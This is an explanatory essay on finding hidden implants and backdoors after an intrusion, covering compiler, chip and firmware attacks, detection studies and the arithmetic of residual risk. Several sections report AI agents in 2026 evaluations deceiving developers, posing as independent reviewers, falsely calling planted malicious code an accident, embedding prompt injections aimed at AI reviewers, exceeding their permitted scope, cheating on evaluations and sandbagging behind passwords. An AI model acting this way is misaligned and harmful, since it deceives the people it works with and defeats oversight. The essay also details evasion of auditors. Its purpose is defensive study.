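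Thompson concluded that no amount of source code checking protects against untrusted code. His backdoored compiler supports this for audits that only read source. But the backdoor is still present in the compiled compiler, where an analyst with trustworthy tools could find it. It also has to recognize the compiler and the login program, so a heavily rewritten login program might escape it. An owner with a second, independent compiler can test for the backdoor by comparing results, a method called diverse double-compiling. Thompson expected implants at lower levels to be harder to detect, and thought a well-installed one in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

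Any scanner that runs on the suspect machine reads files through the operating system, and an altered operating system can return a clean copy of a file while running a different one. A vendor's own checker can fail too, as Ivanti's did in 2024 on compromised network devices. Scanning the disk from another machine avoids the altered operating system but still relies on the disk's firmware to return what is actually stored.

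### Waiting for a trigger

A behavioral test cannot detect an implant while it is dormant. The intruder needs a trigger that will occur at the right time but not during the audit.

A clock or counter is a convenient trigger because the intruder doesn't have to send the machine anything. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, a counter that activates an implant after 2^40 cycles takes about 18 minutes to do so. But engineers test a chip's design in simulation before it is manufactured, and a simulation running at 10,000 cycles a second would take about three and a half years to reach that count. If the intruder expects long tests on the finished chip, adding ten bits to the counter extends the wait to 13 days. Auditors can set a computer's calendar forward to trigger an implant that waits for a date, but that has no effect on a counter like this.

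An input trigger lets the intruder choose when the implant activates and keeps other people from using it. The trigger can be a single secret value, or a series of inputs that look ordinary individually and activate the implant only in the right order. Leichter (2010), in *What is required for trust?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the design of a simple processor. They added about 100 lines to a design of 11,000, which amounted to about 1,000 logic gates on a chip with 1.8 million, and had not tried to make the change as small as possible. Somebody who knew the trigger could defeat any software protection running on the processor, even remotely. According to Leichter, no feasible test could distinguish the altered processor from the original, and only an examination of the design would reveal the change.

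Auditors who have the design can search it for circuits that almost never affect the output, since a circuit waiting for a rare trigger rarely does. This search misses analogue triggers because they don't use ordinary digital logic. Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one, called A2, in 2016. It contains a tiny capacitor, which stores a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. The charge normally leaks away. If a program makes the wire switch often enough, the charge reaches a threshold and the processor gives that program privileges it should not have. Digital simulation doesn't represent the charge because it treats every wire as a 0 or a 1. A chip factory could also add the capacitor after the designers had approved the design, in which case even a perfect review of the design would miss it.

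### Looking like a mistake

Auditors can also find an implant and mistake it for an accidental bug. Large programs contain so many bugs that one more arouses little suspicion. The auditors fix it, record it as a bug and still believe that nobody tampered with the program.

Under Thomas and Francillon's definitions, only evidence from outside the code distinguishes a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability. The same code could therefore be reclassified from a vulnerability to a backdoor if somebody found an email showing that the flaw was deliberate.

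The researchers Andriesse and Bos built a backdoor into Nginx, a popular web server, as their main case study. The altered program makes the common mistake of reading two variables before giving them a value. The variables then hold whatever an earlier part of the program left in the same memory, and a suitably malformed web request leaves the values that open the backdoor. The payload is also hard to see, because its instructions appear only when the processor starts reading the program's bytes from an unusual position.

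This disguise has drawbacks for the intruder. A simple planted bug gives its maker no control over who uses it, as Thomas and Francillon note, and a routine update may remove it. The intruder could restrict access by making the program check for a particular user name before it reaches the buggy code, but such an explicit check would be evidence of intent.

In July 2026, an AI agent claimed that malicious code it had submitted was an accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into simulated networks. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent hid the code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix, then vouched for it from a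 second account, posing as an independent reviewer. When another user flagged the submission as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, replaced the payload with a new variant, and publicly claimed to have corrected an accident. The developer refused the code, so ordinary human review worked here.

### Leaving a decoy

In what Leichter calls the classic trick, an attacker prepares two attacks and lets the target find one, so that the target believes the danger is over. He gives no actual case. Successful decoys would be hard to document, because the victims would think they had found everything.

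A decoy is most convincing if it explains everything the owners have noticed. Suppose they began investigating because files were leaving the network at night. They find and remove a program that does this, and the transfers stop. They now have a complete explanation and a strong reason to reopen the network. Radiologists call a similar error "satisfaction of search," in which finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another.

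Finding an implant should make the owners search harder. Auditors can remove much of a decoy's advantage by deciding in advance what to search and finishing the search whatever they find. A decoy may still mislead them about what to look for. If the first implant is a crude extra password, they may conclude that the intruder was unskilled and skip the firmware.

Leichter describes a related problem with comparing the outputs of chips bought from different suppliers. If two chips disagree, the owner has to work out which one is bad. Even then, the owner has no evidence that the other chip is free of a different implant.

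### Returning from outside the audit's scope

Every audit has a boundary, and an implant outside it can reinfect what the owners have cleaned inside. The hard drive firmware that Thomas and Francillon cite is one example. Wiping a machine may not be enough, because the owners erase a disk by sending commands to its firmware, which carries out the erasure and remains in place afterwards. In principle, altered firmware could tamper with the new operating system as the owners install it.

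In 2018 the security company ESET reported on LoJax, an implant that intruders had placed in the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. LoJax put its companion program back into Windows each time the machine started, so it survived reinstalling Windows and replacing the hard disk.

The source of reinfection can also be another machine or a supplier. If two servers can reinfect each other, cleaning them one at a time can fail because the server still infected can reinfect the clean one. A backup made after the intrusion can restore the implant along with the data. Outside services may also have their own access to a customer's systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports a supply-chain compromise involving ConnectWise Cloud Backup, in which attackers used compromised application identities to attempt sign-ins to more than 2,250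 customers' Microsoft 365 environments. These attempts are not confirmed breaches, but an audit limited to a customer's own machines would not have covered the backup service.

Widening the boundary of an audit makes it harder for an intruder to hide an implant outside it, but the audit takes longer and costs more. At some point the owners have to trust something they have not examined, such as the factory that made the processor.

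### An adversary that can rehearse

Whether all these methods succeed depends on what the auditors do. A capable adversary can predict the auditors' choices, and one that has controlled the owners' infrastructure may already know them. It could have read the security team's procedures and old audit reports, and it would know which scanners the owners use.

An adversary with a copy of the scanner can also test implants before using them. Suppose the scanner detects 95 percent of implants of some kind, and each variant the adversary makes has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping detection. The adversary then needs 20 attempts on average to find a variant that passes. If it makes 100, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. It plants only a variant that passed, so the scanner misses it, even though the 95 percent rate was correct for implants whose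 makers had not tested them against the scanner.

The calculation assumes that each variant's chance of evading the scanner is independent of the others'. If all the variants share a feature that the scanner recognizes, making more of them doesn't help. The adversary also can't rehearse against a method it doesn't know about or can't reproduce. Defenders therefore benefit from using tools that were never on the compromised network and from varying what they inspect.

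AI systems can already produce some variants of this kind. In the tests for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a collection of realistic simulated networks, frontier systems altered their payloads to get past the defenses on the machines they attacked. Progress in avoiding detection is less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored much higher on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at 100 percent against 85, but only slightly higher on evasion, at 52 percent against 51.

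### When the auditors are AI systems

Owners facing such an adversary may want AI auditors, which can read far more code and logs than people can. But if the adversary controlled the servers that run the auditing model, it may have altered the model or its instructions. It can also try to influence an unaltered model through the material under inspection. In the July incident, iTnews reports, the agent's submission included a prompt injection aimed at AI coding assistants that might review the code. A prompt injection is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the attacker's instructions.

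An honest auditing model may still overlook the same things as the adversary if both are copies of one model or learned from much the same data. The adversary can then use its own judgment to estimate what the auditor will miss. Adding copies of the auditor gives less protection than their number suggests, because their errors are not independent.

Anthropic has used one of its models to audit the others. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Anthropic later counted four. In a further scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler first stage had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence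 that the scan detects incidents like those four, but much weaker evidence about any behavior that Claude models tend not to recognize as a problem.

Testing the auditing model beforehand only partly solves this. AISI's summary of a July 2026 study reports cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, and an auditor that cheats might report a search it never carried out. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

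### What AI systems did in the 2026 evaluations

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In May 2026, AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. The ranges were easier than well-defended real networks. AISI noted in July that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

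AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no planted route through them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in December. The network belonged to a fictional research company and had separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. The models had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research section. They received no other guidance, so they had to form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools.

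Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

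Several conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and an error in the network's setup let them reach internal systems from the start. The range ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, and says they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, and the models' success under AISI's easier conditions doesn't clearly contradict that.

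Supply-chain attacks, in which the intruder alters software that the target gets from somebody else, are closer to the problem of hidden implants. A well-known example is the backdoor that a trusted contributor planted in the compression program XZ Utils. AISI tested OpenAI's models in a simulation where internet targets were outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra nevertheless completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the scope. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have acted differently because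 it detected signs of a simulation.

The July incident took place on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The actions were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. iTnews attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Human attackers already use AI in intrusions. The FBI warned in November 2026 that people were using ARTEX, a framework that coordinates AI agents, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also seen attackers use several such frameworks to speed up and expand intrusions.

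None of these accounts documents an AI system planting an implant that survived a clean-up, but the evaluations weren't designed to measure this. In Zero Energy, for example, the models had to obtain one secret, and nobody searched the network afterwards for anything they had left behind. The closest case in these accounts is another episode from AISI's July test, in which one agent left account credentials and other material in public, with instructions for using them. Later agents found and used them. Wiping the test machines would not have removed this material, because it was stored elsewhere. However, the agents reused it during the same series of tests, before any clean-up.

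## How often auditors find what has been planted

Researchers have measured detection rates by hiding implants in chips, source code, compiled programs and language models. Auditors found about nine in ten implants in the most successful tests and did worse than chance in the least successful one. They did best when they had a trusted original to compare with and nobody was trying hard to fool them.

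### Comparing with a trusted original

A chip's logic consists of cells, small standard circuits that each perform a simple operation, and a design file records which cell belongs where. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether auditors can find altered cells by comparing a finished chip with this file. For each of four chips, one team created ten mismatches at random places, where the chip had either a working cell in place of the filler shown in the file or a different cell from the one in the file. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used programs to compare the pictures with the file.

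These auditors found 37 of the 40 altered cells among 3.4 million, on chips from four generations of manufacturing. All three they missed were replaced cells on the newest chip, which had the smallest features (28 nanometers, or billionths of a meter). The programs also flagged 517 unaltered cells, 360 of them on that same chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of these false alarms. The false alarm rate was low, at about one per 6,600 cells, but there were still 14 false alarms for every real alteration found, and somebody has to check each one. Photographing a chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the comparison took another two to five.

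The method destroys the chip, so owners can use it only on samples, not on a chip that will go back into the server. It also relies on Puschner and colleagues' stated assumption that the original design contains no implant. A real attacker wouldn't choose cells at random, and one who knew about the microscope could favor replacements that look almost the same as the original cells.

For software, an earlier version of the program can serve as the original. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in each change to an open-source program. It relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and keeping the ones that reach new parts of the code. Lily watches the program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to read a file, for example, or to start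 another program. It works as follows:

1. Run the new version on ordinary inputs saved from earlier tests, and note which combinations of system calls occur.
2. Fuzz the new version for ten minutes.
3. Report any input that produces a combination not seen in step 1, unless the old version produces the same combination for that input.

One of the test cases was a real backdoor in vsFTPd, a file server. Attackers had replaced the official release with one that gave complete control of the machine to anybody who logged in with a user name containing a smiley, ":)". Lily's fuzzer eventually tried such a name, and the program made system calls it never made otherwise. The compromised release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily's report narrowed these down to seven.

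Kokkonis and colleagues planted 13 backdoors, three of them copies of real ones, in 13 programs. They hid each backdoor in a single change and in full releases, 50 releases in all, and ran the detector Lily 20 times on every case. Lily found the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on single changes and 83 percent of runs on releases. It raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs on changes without a backdoor, or 0.2 percent, and in 43 of 1,000 runs on clean releases, or 4.3 percent. Two updates to one sound library accounted for 40 of those 43 false alarms.

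Detection rates varied widely between programs. Lily found the backdoor in every run for seven of the 13 programs, but in only about 40 percent of runs for three others. The older releases of those three came with immature test programs that exercised too little of the code.

Lily cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the old version. Owners who want to use Lily after an intrusion therefore need a version from before the intruder arrived.

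### Searching without an original

Often the owners have only the compiled program. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) built an earlier tool for this case, described in *ROSA*, which compares how a program behaves on different inputs. It relies on the assumption that two inputs that take nearly the same route through a program should lead to the same system calls. Suppose a program checks passwords before running a command, and someone has added a secret password, "let_me_in". Every other wrong password leads to an error message, but "let_me_in" runs the command. Rosa fuzzes the program for a minute to collect ordinary inputs, and then for up to eight hours more. It compares each new input with the saved one that took the most similar route, and reports any difference in their system calls.

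The test collection had 17 backdoors, seven of them real, from routers and from attacks on open-source projects. A researcher who had not worked on the detection tool Rosa planted nine more in widely used programs, and Rosa's developers searched those programs without knowing how the backdoors worked. Rosa found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs (87 percent), after an hour and a half on average. An expert then had to check about seven reports per program, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that searches a program for suspicious fixed text, found only four of the 17 and left an average of 308 strings to check.

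In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never hit the trigger. Whenever the fuzzer did hit a trigger, Rosa recognized the backdoor. Ten of the failures involved a Belkin router, for which every run with the standard starting inputs failed. Rosa's developers then tried starting inputs aimed at web addresses, a convenient place to hide a trigger, and seven of ten runs succeeded. The claim that Rosa finds all 17 backdoors depends on this second attempt. Repeating a search helps when the misses are bad luck, but ten more runs on the Belkin router with the standard inputs would probably have failed too.

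An AI system can read a program instead of running it, so it doesn't need to guess the trigger. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and removed the names that help a reader understand compiled code. They then gave AI agents the compiled programs and free tools for taking them apart, such as Ghidra. In most tasks, an agent succeeded only if it gave the exact location of the function that contained the backdoor.

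In Quesma's report on whether AI models can find backdoors in machine code, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 percent of the time. On clean programs, the models reported backdoors or other problems that weren't there 28 percent of the time. Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks and shows that models with higher detection rates don't always raise more false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also reached 49 percent, with false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex reached 46 percent with no false alarms. With so few tasks, the difference between 46 and 49 percent means little.

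Grabowski and colleagues did not try to disguise these backdoors well, and they think a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily. They also left out programs written in Go because the free tools could not take them apart properly. The 49 percent rate therefore applies to simple implants in programs that the tools could take apart.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues had planted in dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses. The seven added lines made dnsmasq run any command contained in a certain kind of network packet. The model found the function and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as the program's normal way of running scripts and never checked where the commands came from. Models also raised false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that one server would execute whatever somebody typed as a cache setting, although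 the source code only reads that setting as a number.

### When the people hiding the implants fight back

Kokkonis and colleagues also tested Lily against an attacker who knows how it works. Lily treats whatever the program does on its saved inputs as normal, so the attacker can try to slip in some that trigger the backdoor. With 100 such inputs added, Lily's detection rate fell from 90 to 54 percent for single changes and from 83 to 46 percent for releases.

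A stricter version of Lily discards every saved input on which the old and new programs behave differently. It brought detection back to 90 and 84 percent. But some of the discarded inputs were legitimate, so false alarms on clean software rose to about 2.5 percent for single changes and 18 percent for releases. Nobody has yet tested the stricter version against an attack designed with it in mind.

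The worst result came from a contest between two teams of three or four people each. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran it at AISI with partners from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five language models. Two had an implant in their weights that made them do badly on certain tests of ability unless the input contained a password, which was the trigger. The other three were clean, but the team had given them harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

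In 160 person-hours, the auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two implants and flagged all three clean models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they judged two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin for each model.

Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. In the practice round, the team planting the implants made only a token effort to hide them, and the auditors' methods mostly worked but missed one implant. This is thin evidence, but like the tests of Lily, it suggests that detection depends heavily on how hard the other side tries to hide the implants.

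In the contest, retraining a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both implanted models. It sometimes improved clean models too, so it did not reliably show which models had implants. But an owner who only wanted to remove the implants could retrain all five models without knowing which ones had them.

The percentages in this table are only roughly comparable, because some count implants and others count runs.

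| Test | Implants | What the auditors had | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues, chips | 40 altered cells on four chips | Microscope pictures and the design file | 37 of 40 | 517 cells of 3.4 million |
| Lily, single changes (Kokkonis and colleagues) | 13 | Source code of the old and new versions | 90% of runs; 54% after tampering | 0.2% of runs |
| Lily, releases (Kokkonis and colleagues) | 50 | Source code of the old and new versions | 83% of runs; 46% after tampering | 4.3% of runs |
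| Rosa (Kokkonis and colleagues) | 17 | The compiled program | 87% of runs | About 7 reports to check per program |
| BinaryAudit (Grabowski and colleagues) | Backdoors in part of the 33 tasks | The compiled program and free analysis tools | 49% for the best models | 28% on clean programs, across models |
| Language models (Taylor and colleagues) | 2 among five models | The models, later with permission to retrain them | 1 of 2 in the first phase | All 3 clean models in the first phase |

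### The backdoor in XZ Utils

Chance has played a large part in finding implants outside the laboratory. The best-known case is the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program thousands of other projects use. The backdoor let its owner into servers through OpenSSH, the program most Linux machines use for remote logins.

Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to XZ Utils for about two years and had become one of its maintainers. The main part of the backdoor was in the project's public files, disguised as compressed test data. A script included only in the official release packages unpacked this data and built it into the program.

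This design defeated several kinds of audit at once. Anyone reading the public files saw test data that looked like random bytes, which is normal in a compression project. Lily's developers note that the attackers also disabled the project's automatic fuzzing. Fuzzing would have been unlikely to find the backdoor anyway, because it opened only for someone who could produce a valid digital signature. The backdoor also altered the program's code while the program was running, which hinders tools that analyze a program without running it.

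Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. In March 2024 he was measuring performance on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, and noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29. By then the compromised releases had reached the test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

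Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor while investigating a delay, not during an audit. If the backdoor's code had been faster, he would have had no delay to investigate. The case gives defenders some hope, because a complicated implant has side effects that its maker may not foresee. Many people have a chance to notice them in widely used software, but a company's private systems have far fewer observers.

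Simpler attacks on open-source projects also went unnoticed for a while. Attackers' versions of vsFTPd and ProFTPD, another file server, stayed on the official download sites for days. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects. They estimate that Lily would have prevented three of these attempts, not including the one on XZ Utils.

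### Why detection after a real attack is probably lower

The people who hid the implants in these tests were mostly no more skilled than the auditors, and several were hardly trying. An intruder more capable than the auditors would hide implants better and could test them against the auditors' tools beforehand. The measured rates don't directly show how often auditors would catch such an intruder, but the drop from 90 to 54 percent came from a single trick that Lily's own developers thought of.

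The auditors in the experiments also knew where to look and roughly what to look for. Grabowski and colleagues gave each agent one program, or a choice of three, and told it to look for malicious code. Owners who have just driven out an intruder also know that something may be there, which helps, because reviewers often find a flaw they had overlooked once somebody warns them about it. But a company's auditors may have to search thousands of programs, plus firmware and user accounts. If they have time to examine a third of the places where an implant could be, and would find 90 percent of the implants there, their overall detection rate is 30 percent, assuming the implant is equally likely to be anywhere.

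Tests can overstate how often auditors find implants, because researchers tend to model test implants on known ones, which are those somebody managed to find. Suppose intruders plant 50 simple implants and 50 well-hidden ones, and auditors find 90 percent of the simple ones and 10 percent of the others. The known implants are then 45 simple ones and 5 well-hidden ones. If a researcher uses those 50 to test auditors with the same detection rates, the auditors will find about 41, or 82 percent, even though they would find only 50 percent of everything the intruders planted.

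Rosa's test collection is an example of this selection. Kokkonis and colleagues followed up 15 reports of real backdoors. They could not get copies of four or make two others run on a modern computer. One turned out to be a harmless feature that earlier researchers had mistaken for a backdoor. They also left out XZ Utils, because no fuzzer could produce the signature in a reasonable time. That left the seven real backdoors in the test. Leaving out XZ Utils was sensible for a comparison of fuzzing tools, and they explain it openly, but the 87 percent success rate therefore applies to a collection without the backdoor they call particularly intricate. Lily's 13 backdoors come from the same collection, so they too were already known to be findable by fuzzing.

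Some conditions made the tests harder than a real investigation. Lily had only ten minutes per run, and the AI agents had no source code or commercial tools. After a real intrusion, investigators can spend weeks, combine several methods and study the intruder's traces in the logs. Extra time alone may not help much, since running Lily for up to an hour improved detection only slightly. But a thorough investigation could well find an ordinary intruder's simple backdoor more often than these tests did. If the intruder is more capable than the auditors, the detection rates from these tests are more likely to be too high than too low.

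### Whether AI auditors will close the gap

The best reason for optimism is that AI auditors can read everything. Human auditors have to choose which parts of a large system to examine, and fuzzing tests only the code it reaches. In a sample of 337 changes to open-source programs, Lily's fuzzer reached about 32 percent of the changed lines on average. An AI system could read the rest. It could also notice a signature check that doesn't belong in a compression program, even though it could never produce a signature that would pass it.

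AI auditors are also improving. According to Quesma, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, found 21 percent of the backdoors in compiled programs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 49 percent. Newer, stronger models, including the GPT-6 models that broke into AISI's hardened network, may do considerably better. Owners can also keep a copy of a suspect disk and have each new model examine it. An implant on that copy can't change its disguise, so later models may find it even if today's miss it.

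Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-5.4 found 2 percent of the backdoors at its ordinary setting and 18 percent at its most thorough, while the earlier GPT-5.2 Codex found 46 percent. Owners can't assume that a newer model is a better auditor, and would first have to test it on implants they planted themselves.

Reading all the code also doesn't help if the agent misunderstands it. Claude Opus 4.6 read the code for the dnsmasq backdoor but dismissed it as harmless. Grabowski and colleagues saw other agents spend all their effort on harmless libraries while the backdoor was in a different part of the program. More reading time might have helped those agents.

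False alarms become a bigger problem as the auditor reads more. At a rate of 28 percent, an audit of 10,000 clean programs would produce 2,800 false reports. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001 percent, which would produce one false report in every ten such audits. GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms, but it was tested on a small number of programs. Even if all 33 tasks had been clean programs, a result of no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of almost 9 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.001 percent, a model would have to examine about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

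False alarms matter less after a serious intrusion if the owners can replace any suspicious program with a fresh copy. A sensitive AI auditor can then be useful even if it often flags clean programs.

The intruder's AI systems are improving too, and Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their malware to evade publicly available models. Future auditors may eventually find implants that today's miss, but the owners have to decide whether to restore service based on what today's auditors find. People planted all the implants in these experiments, so the results don't show how well auditors find implants hidden by an AI system, which matters most here. A more relevant test would let one strong AI system practice against the auditors' tools and hide implants in a large network, then have an equally strong system look for them.

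## What a clean result says about the chance of a remaining implant

The chance that an implant remains after a clean audit depends on both the auditors' detection rate and how likely an implant was before the audit began. The same clean result should therefore be less reassuring for a network that a skilled intruder controlled for months than for a server that somebody entered for five minutes.

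### Calculating the remaining doubt

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the system contains an implant (the prior), and let d be the detection rate. An audit can come back clean in two ways. Either there is an implant and the auditors miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no implant, which has probability 1 − p. The remaining doubt is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

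remaining doubt = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. It leaves out false alarms for now.

Suppose 1,000 networks have each suffered an intrusion and half of them contain an implant, so p is 50 percent. Auditors with a detection rate of 90 percent find the implant in 450 of the 500 networks that have one and miss it in 50. The 500 networks without an implant all pass. Of the 550 networks with a clean result, 50 contain an implant, so the remaining doubt is 9.1 percent.

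If a second, independent audit examines those 550 networks, it misses the implant in five of the 50 that have one. That leaves five implanted networks among the 505 that pass, or 0.99 percent. Each further clean audit divides the odds of an implant by ten, so on this calculation owners could become as confident as they liked by repeating the audit enough times.

### Why repeating the audit stops helping

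That conclusion depends on the audits being independent, and they rarely are. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem with programs that separate teams write to do the same job. In the experiments it reports, using several such programs improved reliability by much less than independent failures would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

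Some implants are also harder to find than others. Suppose each audit finds 99 percent of one half of all implants and 81 percent of the other half. The average is still 90 percent, so one clean audit still leaves a 9.1 percent chance that an implant remains. But two clean audits leave a 1.8 percent chance, instead of the 0.99 percent they would leave if all implants were equally hard to find, because most of the implants that the first audit misses are hard ones.

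The extreme case is a blind spot, where every available audit has a detection rate of zero. Suppose 20 percent of implants lie in one, and each audit finds 90 percent of the rest. Of the 500 implants in the example, 100 are in the blind spot. The first audit misses all of these and 40 of the other 400, so 140 of the 640 networks that pass contain an implant, or 21.9 percent. A second audit reduces the 40 to four, which leaves 104 among 604, or 17.2 percent. Further audits can find only those last four, so the chance that a passing network contains an implant never falls below 100 in 600, or 16.7 percent.

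Once auditors have found nearly everything they can find, another clean result is almost equally likely whether or not an implant remains, so it is very little evidence. Owners then gain more from a different kind of audit, even a narrow one. After two clean audits, a third clean audit of the same kind lowers the chance that an implant remains from 17.2 to 16.7 percent. A clean result from a new method that covers only half of the blind spot, and finds 90 percent of the implants in that half, lowers it to 10.6 percent.

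The 20 percent is how often intruders use the blind spot, not the share of known hiding techniques that fall in it. If intruders have tested their implants against the auditors' tools, and so use the blind spot 80 percent of the time, clean audits can't lower the chance of a remaining implant below 44 percent. If intruders always use it, the chance stays at 50 percent after any number of clean audits.

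### Why audits don't reveal the size of the blind spot

Ecologists estimate how many fish they haven't caught by marking and releasing the ones they have, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are marked, the first catch missed few fish. Auditors could try the same with two audits of one system, comparing the implants each one finds.

Suppose a system contains 100 implants, 20 of them in a blind spot that two independent audits share. Each audit finds 72 of the other 80, including about 65 that both find. The ecologists' formula estimates the total by multiplying the two audits' counts and dividing by the overlap, which gives 72 × 72 / 65, or about 80. The estimate would be the same if the blind spot held 2,000 implants or none, because implants that neither audit can find don't affect any of the three counts.

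*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, partly because the method requires the two catches to be independent, and a program's outputs are not independent. The paper concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered.

Planting test implants doesn't solve the problem either, since defenders can only plant the kinds they know about. When a new method finds an implant that older audits missed, it shows that those audits may have had a blind spot, but not how much the new method misses.

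### Sampling a large fleet

Companies with thousands of machines may not be able to examine them all, and some examinations destroy what they examine. In *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest works out how large a random sample must be to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad object. He was writing about elections, where the objects might be precincts or voting machines.

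If one of 1,000 machines is altered, a sample of u machines includes it with probability u/1,000, so owners have to inspect 950 to have a 95% chance of including it. If ten are altered, they need to inspect only about 260, because finding any one of the ten is enough. For n machines with b altered, Rivest's approximation of the sample size needed for the same 95% chance is n(1 − e^(−3/b)).

The 3 comes from a simpler calculation. If a fraction f of the machines is altered, the chance that t random picks all miss them is (1 − f)^t. This falls to 5 percent when ft is about 3, so the owners need enough picks to expect three altered machines among them. With ten altered machines in 1,000, that means 300 picks, which would cover about 259 different machines because some would be picked more than once.

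A fixed rule such as "inspect 1 percent" therefore has no general justification. In a fleet of 1,000 machines, it means inspecting ten. If ten machines in the fleet have been altered, the chance of catching at least one of them is less than 10 percent.

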